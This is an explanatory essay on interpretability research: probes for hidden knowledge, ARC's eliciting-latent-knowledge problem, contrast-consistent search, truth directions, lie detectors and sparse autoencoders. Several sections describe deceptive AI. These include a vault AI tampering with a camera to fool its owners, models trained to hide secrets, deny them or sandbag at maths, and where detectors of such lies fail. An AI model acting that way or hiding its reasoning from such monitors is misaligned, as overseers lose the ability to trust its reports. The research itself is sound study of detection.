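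Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for beliefs, the edited model does not fully believe that the tower is in Rome. Unedited models also have a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues note that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so changing both takes two edits.

### Ranking answers instead of asking for one

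Counting a model's facts by asking questions is hard when it stores some facts in only one direction, because a wrong answer may only mean that the question asked for the fact in the other direction. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore score many possible answers to a question and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define the model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

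Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the candidates are two correct answers, "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and three wrong ones, "Lyon", "Marseille" and "London". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If the answers, from highest score to lowest, are Paris, Lyon, the city of Paris, Marseille, London, then "Paris" scores higher than all three wrong answers and "the city of Paris" scores higher than two. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so *K* is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model has perfect knowledge of the fact when *K* is 1.

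The definition works with scores from any source, so it can compare what a model expresses with what it holds inside. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another is the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which estimates whether the answer is correct from the model's activations as it processes the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

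In one example, researchers asked the model Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
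| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four. When asked to check answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. Only the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

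Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them. The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between 0.5 and 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at checking answers when asked.

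In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of questions, the probe scored it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. These missing answers limit how much accuracy can improve by choosing better among the samples. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the list had always included the right answer.

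### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

All of this depends on a probe that researchers trained with 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that a probe can supply an answer that the model does not, and Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They used a linear probe, removed test questions from its training data and, for marriages, also made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question. The probe therefore could not have memorised who makes the B58.

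They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one that the model produced at a more random setting. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject rather than which answer was right. This choice also makes the evidence that the model knows answers it never gives more convincing. In training, the correct answer was always the model's first choice, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have given a lower score to an answer the model never gave.

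A probe could still learn something more general, such as what a plausible manufacturer looks like. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds two sources for the signals of truth that probes read. One depends on information passing from the question to the answer and is more common when the model has the relevant knowledge. The other depends on patterns in the answer itself and is more common with obscure subjects. Since the models in *Inside-Out* got most questions wrong, the probe may have relied on patterns in the answer for some of them.

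*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) objects that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. When a model makes an error by association, its internal processing looks almost the same as when it recalls a fact. "BMW" for the B58 looks like such an error, yet the probe ranked it below both correct answers. One example isn't conclusive, but ranking answers to a single question is a harder test than separating true statements from false ones across many subjects, because the probe can't succeed just by detecting that the subject is familiar.

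A direct way to test whether the probe is reading something particular to the model is to try making the same predictions from another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) did this for a related task, predicting whether a model's answer would be correct. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a model's own activations had no general advantage over another model's, partly because the models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. This is evidence of private knowledge, but much less of it than a 40% gap might suggest, although the two numbers measure different things. If another model's activations also predict that an answer is right, that model may know the same fact.

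### Facts that need the right context

Researchers may not need a probe to find hidden knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for it using only the answers that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave to questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the preceding text of the original article. They count it as known only if the model can usually answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. A model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

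The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third when answering immediately. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model that passed each question 93% of the time, independently, would fail at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts. The pattern of failures is harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the most popular pages and 63.3% from the least popular. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but they were no harder when the model could choose from a list.

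When models built to reason in intermediate text did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but otherwise failed to recall. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so they were probably not just working out the answers from other facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons this helps. The extra text gives the model more computation regardless of its content, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

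Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only inside a model. That would change how we interpret the answers that *Inside-Out* did not obtain in 1,000 attempts. Its prompts told the models to return only the answer, so every attempt was an immediate reply to the same wording. A model might have produced some of the missing answers if it had first been allowed to write about the subject of the question.

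## Searching for a model's own record of what is true

Gekhman and colleagues could train their probe because they already knew the answers to their questions, such as which company makes the Volvo B58. Such a probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, but nobody can supply the labels needed to train it on those. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, described this problem, which it called "eliciting latent knowledge", through a thought experiment about a diamond.

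### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault's security machinery is too complicated for its owners to operate, so they leave it to an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video of a diamond on its pedestal looks good even if the actions swapped the real diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

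To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The owners could therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training might produce.

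The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?":

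| Case | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | none | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, where the two reporters give the same answers and so fit the labels equally well. If the people who write the labels sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes.

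One remedy is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will now make errors in training that the translator avoids. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would match the operator's labels. It would fail only when the AI system exploited something that no person understands, such as an unknown effect in the camera's transistors, and nobody could have labelled that case.

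Another remedy keeps the same labels but penalises complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, whereas the translator only has to convert the predictor's terms into human ones, which ought to be simpler. This remedy can fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, a translator that counts the people in the room has to identify molecules from the atoms, then solid bodies, then people. Each extra layer makes the translator more complicated while the human picture of the world stays the same size, so eventually the penalty favours the simulator.

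The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a prize competition for further ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator answers "yes" to every convincing video and the translator does not. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

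These counterexamples describe possible models and are not evidence that any such model exists. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. They find it plausible that the simplest training would produce an honest reporter in practice. Christiano put the chance that the worst case has a solution at perhaps 50%.

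*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model will learn to please its judge, and tries to change which judge it pleases. The researchers trained a model to check users' answers to one-digit additions. They rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, but each prompt stated how easily the judge could be swayed. They then told the model that the judge could not be swayed at all, which no training prompt had said. On average it accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions, though three of the nine training runs showed little benefit. The method works around a judge's known weaknesses, but in the diamond case, a model told to expect a perfect judge might still simulate a very careful person.

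### A probe trained on consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth without any labels, so that there would be no human judgment to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS starts from a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gives the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers record the activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is its number for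 "Yes" and *p*⁻ its number for "No", training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2:

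- consistency: [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)]² = 0.1² = 0.01
- confidence: 0.2² = 0.04
- total loss: 0.05

Answering 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The researchers get an answer to the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, or "Yes".

Swapping the two numbers leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to say that cats are not mammals. Training on this loss can therefore separate statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also sketched a way to choose without labels.

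"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative, stories to complete and questions about a passage. The averages exclude one model because it had already trained on most of these sets. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for models that favoured one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

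CCS's four-point advantage over asking is useful but does not show that it can detect what a model knows when the model's answers are false. To test this, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to know more than its answers showed, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused it rather than the wrong answers. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were lying, because they knew of no suitable setup.

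### Everything else that is consistent

The case for CCS depends on few other features of a model's activations being as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. They used the words "Banana" and "Shed", which they added at random to the ends of prompts about film reviews. Imagine a probe that ignores the review. For prompts with "Shed" it gives the "positive" text 1 and the "negative" text 0, and for prompts with "Banana" it does the reverse. The loss is then:

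- Shed: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0
- Banana: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

A perfect truth probe would also have a loss of zero, the lowest possible. But the probe in the cat example, which gave the right answer with a little uncertainty, had a loss of 0.05, which is higher than the loss of a probe that detects bananas.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. With ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews well. When they added the random words, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

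The banana test was artificial, so they also tried something more natural. They added an opinion to each review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. The prompt made this result easier to get, since it introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

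In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting earlier texts by topic and getting every company wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the new text. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also needed no labels were much less affected.

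These results raise the human simulator problem again. A language model learns from text by people who disagree with each other, so representing what different people believe would help it, and a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Burns had argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features of this kind, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, covering political groups, superstitions and famous people, but nobody in this exchange had counted them. They also caution that the probe in the first Alice experiment may not represent her belief at all, since it could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

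The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations for each question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1, yet it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers. Most of the success therefore seems to come from comparing "Yes" with "No" texts and finding where the differences vary most.

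If so, one repair is to remove prominent features that are unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately before searching for a direction. If prompts with "Banana" and "Shed" form two clusters, normalising removes the difference between them. The method can't distinguish the model's own view from Alice's when both remain in the activations.

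CCS can fail even without a planted distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using LLaMA 30B. In one layer the loss was only 0.003, but accuracy was 56.8%, barely above the minimum. The probe's output averaged 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", although subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

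### A direction for truth

Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann first trained probes on no negated sentences, before training the ones described earlier, which had seen some. In one layer, these first probes correctly classified 82.1% of statements about scientific facts but only 37.3% of negated ones. A probe that had learned nothing about negated sentences would be right about half the time, so being wrong nearly two times in three suggests that these probes were detecting something systematic.

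A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn to detect whether a sentence would be true without its "not". Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. "The earth orbits the sun" has *t* = 1 and *n* = 1, and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" has *t* = −1 and *n* = −1, so the product *t* × *n* is +1 for both. In training data without negations, *t* and *t* × *n* are always equal, so a probe may learn to read either one. Its accuracy on negated sentences would be 100% if it read only *t*, 0% if it read only *t* × *n*, and somewhere between if it read a mixture, as with the 37.3%. The same problem had arisen in another form with the Othello probes, because a disc's colour was the product of whose disc it was and whose turn it was.

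*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper, found two directions of this kind in several language models, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A classifier using both separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The probes failed on negated sentences because they had been trained on data in which the two directions could not be told apart, so their failure does not show that models lack a representation of truth.

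In 2023, Marks and Tegmark had made a more direct case for a truth direction, using labeled data. They used only short, unambiguous statements, such as 1,496 sentences saying that a city is in a certain country, along with their negations. True and false statements separated along a line in the activations, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. Shifting the activations along this direction made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This is the same kind of evidence that the board edits provided for Othello.

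Using simple statements made the experiment cleaner, but it limits the conclusion. In a set of facts about cities, the true statements are also commonly believed, easy to check online and stated in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann list a dozen or so such properties and argue that researchers cannot rule them all out, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth people agree on. A probe that detected what an informed person would accept, which in ARC's terms is a human simulator, would score perfectly.

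Researchers can separate some of these properties by training a model to give wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly in ordinary contexts and to make systematic errors when the prompt contained a particular marker. These are planted test models, meaning models that researchers have given a known peculiarity in order to score a method. Researchers know both the right answer and the wrong one the model has learned to give, so they can see which of the two a probe matches. Linear probes, particularly in the middle layers, usually matched the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

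This is the best evidence so far that a probe can recover an answer that a model has learned not to give. It still does not cover the last row of the diamond table. People knew the right answers, so a probe that detects what an informed person would say could also have passed.

### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, so a lie detector must compare what the model says with what it believes. A probe for truth is not enough by itself, because a model that repeats a common misconception may have no better information.

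Researchers have also found it hard to make activation-based lie detectors respond only to lying. The forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* examined one that also reacted to negations, trivial changes of wording and topics merely related to lying. The detector had been trained on pairs of facts and lies. Adding pairs of fiction and lies, with the fiction marked as honest, stopped it from reacting to fiction. This fix worked for an ordinary probe trained on labels but not for every method tried, and it addressed only a confusion that someone had already noticed.

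Collecting the examples is harder still. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't tell how well a detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence by reflex, without internally marking it as false. Because the output is the same in all three cases, researchers can't tell from the output alone whether to label it a lie.

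Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that testing a lie detector is circular, because a fair test requires proof that the test model believes the opposite of what it says, and obtaining that proof is itself a form of lie detection. The tests will therefore tend to contain lies that some method can already catch. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things and found little evidence for the supposed beliefs in most of them. The developers had generally checked only that each model behaved as intended, which was enough for most developers' purposes.

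Some models gave false reports about themselves even before anyone trained them to deceive. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and concealment, and in 17% to 27% of its answers it admitted to things nobody had trained it to do. Whether a model built on Llama admits or denies having a secret is therefore a poor guide to what it believes.

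They therefore trained 13 new models that consider their secret in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some know the user's gender, let it influence their advice and claim not to know it. Another deliberately does badly at maths. The researchers also checked that the supposed belief affected the models' behaviour on new tasks that did not ask about it. On 94% of new questions, the maths model reasoned about underperforming. This check matters because training had shaped the written reasoning as well as the answers, so the models might have learned only to write about a secret.

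For comparison, they also collected lies that 31 ordinary models told when a prompt gave them a reason to, such as an instruction, pressure or a role to play. The questions came from a trivia set, and the researchers first confirmed that each model gave the right answer to a neutral prompt. They scored four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised, so that guessing scores 0.5. On these prompted lies, detection was better with more capable models, and the three detectors that did not read the written reasoning had typical scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models from which the researchers built their 13. On the 13 trained models, the typical scores were:

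| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | the probabilities of the model's answers to other questions | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations after someone asks the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Reasoning judge | the model's written reasoning | 0.82 |

The judge reads the same reasoning that the researchers used to verify the beliefs, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the judge's score as partly an artefact of that choice. If a model kept its secret out of its reasoning, the judge would have no evidence to work from.

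The other detectors may have scored low because training a model to lie changes how it represents what it is doing, or because the new tests used an unfamiliar kind of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to conceal the user's gender in the same way. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed on these models too, so they do not carry over to this kind of lie, whether trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well on the prompted models and failed only on the trained ones, so the training itself seems to have caused its failure.

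This result also affects what we can conclude from the quirky models. Cooney and colleagues suspect that most models trained to underperform until the prompt contains a password do so by reflex, and a model that makes errors whenever a marker appears may be similar. This hardly matters for a probe that looks for the right answer, since the answer can be decodable whether or not the errors are reflexive. But because the errors may be reflexive, the probe's success on such a model is weak evidence that it would expose a lie.

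Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about whether a model is lying. Even after much tuning, their best detector that read a single layer of activations scored only 0.84 on prompted lies by Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models they tested. They think a detector of this quality could still help an auditor who combines it with other evidence, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies. To make detectors more reliable, they suggest reading several layers at once and training the detectors on many different models that have learned to deceive.

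## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

A truth probe can only find a property that researchers have already thought of and can label. The opposite approach is to examine a network's parts one at a time and work out what each represents, without deciding in advance what to look for. This works only if each part makes sense on its own. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but for several years most of the field believed that they didn't make sense individually. The best-known evidence was a neuron in a model that recognises photographs, which responded to both cats and cars.

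The neuron, called 4e:55, is unit 55 in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that argued for studying networks neuron by neuron. Many of the neurons they examined responded to something obvious, such as a curve or a dog's head, but this one responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They considered whether these had something in common and decided they didn't, because the artificial images that excited the neuron most showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. They called the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

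A neuron like this is a poor guide to what a network knows, because its activation doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Another finding suggested that the mixing served a purpose. One neuron in InceptionV1 detected cars, but the next layer spread its signal across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. They called this superposition.

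### Five concepts in two neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that carry five concepts, each with its own direction instead of its own neuron. In a version of that example, the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
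| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| star | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Someone who watched only neuron A would see its activation rise for dogs, apples and boats and would call it polysemantic. The two neurons' activations together identify a concept if it is the only one present. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is the direction for "apple" at 62% of its usual strength.

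Superposition is therefore useful when features rarely occur together, and features interfere much less as the number of neurons grows. If identical directions overlap by 1 and perpendicular ones by 0, neighbouring concepts in the table overlap by 0.31. Two random directions across 512 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a large network could store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between them.

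In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the networks arranged them in a pentagon. This showed that training can produce superposition, but not that it had done so in InceptionV1 or any language model. If it had, which features shared a neuron would be close to arbitrary, because a network could arrange its features in many almost equally good ways. Researchers would have to recover the features' directions before they could study anything else.

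### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation *h* from the original model and computes a list of strengths *f*, one for each entry in a large dictionary, setting any negative strength to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions *d* (leaving out a constant offset):

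*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Nobody tells it what the directions should be. Researchers run the original model on a great deal of text, collect the activations, and train the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second penalizes strength, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could keep the penalty small by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

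Suppose the dictionary already contains the five directions in the table, and λ is 0.1. The activation (1, 0) could be "dog" at strength 1. It could also be "apple" and "boat" at 1.62 each, because their effects on neuron B cancel. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 0.10 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so training favours "dog".

The same rule can also pick the wrong description. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the activation is (0.19, 0.59), and the correct description has a penalty of 0.20, while a single faint "apple" has a penalty of 0.06. Such coincidences are rarer with thousands of neurons, but the loss still rewards the shortest description of an activation, which may not match what the model represented. Later designs replace the penalty with other limits, such as keeping only a fixed number of the strongest entries, and have the same problem.

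In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A person rated how well they could explain the neurons and dictionary entries on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median dictionary entry scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company later used related dictionaries to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an answer.

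### Where the dictionaries fell short

One way to test a dictionary is to replace an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and let the model finish its computation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers requires several replacements, which may make the predictions even worse. Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, replied that he basically agreed and that he wanted researchers to judge dictionaries on explanations too, specifically on whether anyone could state the necessary and sufficient conditions for an entry to activate.

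Many entries did badly by that standard. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a history from September 2026, gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might activate on any vaguely religious passage, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also produced different dictionaries for the same model. Perhaps most awkwardly, sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get label-quality scores similar to those for trained models. The untrained Othello network had served as the same kind of check, but probes did much worse on it than on the trained one.

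Dictionaries also did worse than simpler methods at practical tasks. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Stanford, tested how well methods detect a given concept in text and steer a model towards it. For detection, sparse autoencoders did worse than a method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the steering result.

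In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment. The team had hoped that classifiers built on dictionary entries would be better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, but they did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, which were nearly perfect. The team stopped prioritising research on sparse autoencoders. Its leader, Neel Nanda, who had earlier found the "mine" and "yours" code in Othello-GPT, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called really boring. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* then described giving up on reverse-engineering whole models in favour of work that researchers can test on specific safety problems.

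These comparisons are a little unfair to the dictionaries, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because they might find concepts nobody had thought to list. But that ability is much less useful if they do not find the features that a model computes with.

### A V shape

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay that withdrew the conclusion he had helped to establish. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its main evidence and that neurons were readable all along.

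He began with 4e:55. He looked again at the images that excite it for something they had in common, and after a few seconds saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. This description can be tested on pictures of other objects, which matters because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two pictures. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames excite it and rounded shapes suppress it.

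InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, which detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects, according to passages of the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. Cammarata suggests trying to describe an unreadable neuron without listing nouns. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board likewise became easy to read once researchers stopped labelling discs as black and white.

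Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Neuron 4e:55 alone still can't show whether a picture contains a cat. The revision matters more for the theory, because superposition predicts a nearly arbitrary grouping, and a neuron that groups things by shape is generalising.

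Cammarata also takes back the other piece of evidence from 2020, the car signal that spread into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car signal there, something in a later layer should read that combination of neurons, and he says nothing does. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

His experiments on vision models are better evidence than either reinterpretation. He blames the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers on design flaws that later architectural changes happen to fix. When he and Olah first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it with those changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and now considers 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have fixed it.

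He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a small network will use the same neurons for unrelated things. He reports that the small versions instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. The weakness of both experiments is that they rely on his own judgement of what is "easy to interpret".

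Some neurons still seem to respond to several different things, and Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, one language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step follows reasonably from the one before. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too seemed to be expanding to detect related things. This explains how such a neuron develops, but it doesn't make the finished neuron easier to read. Someone who sees it fire still has to find out whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself".

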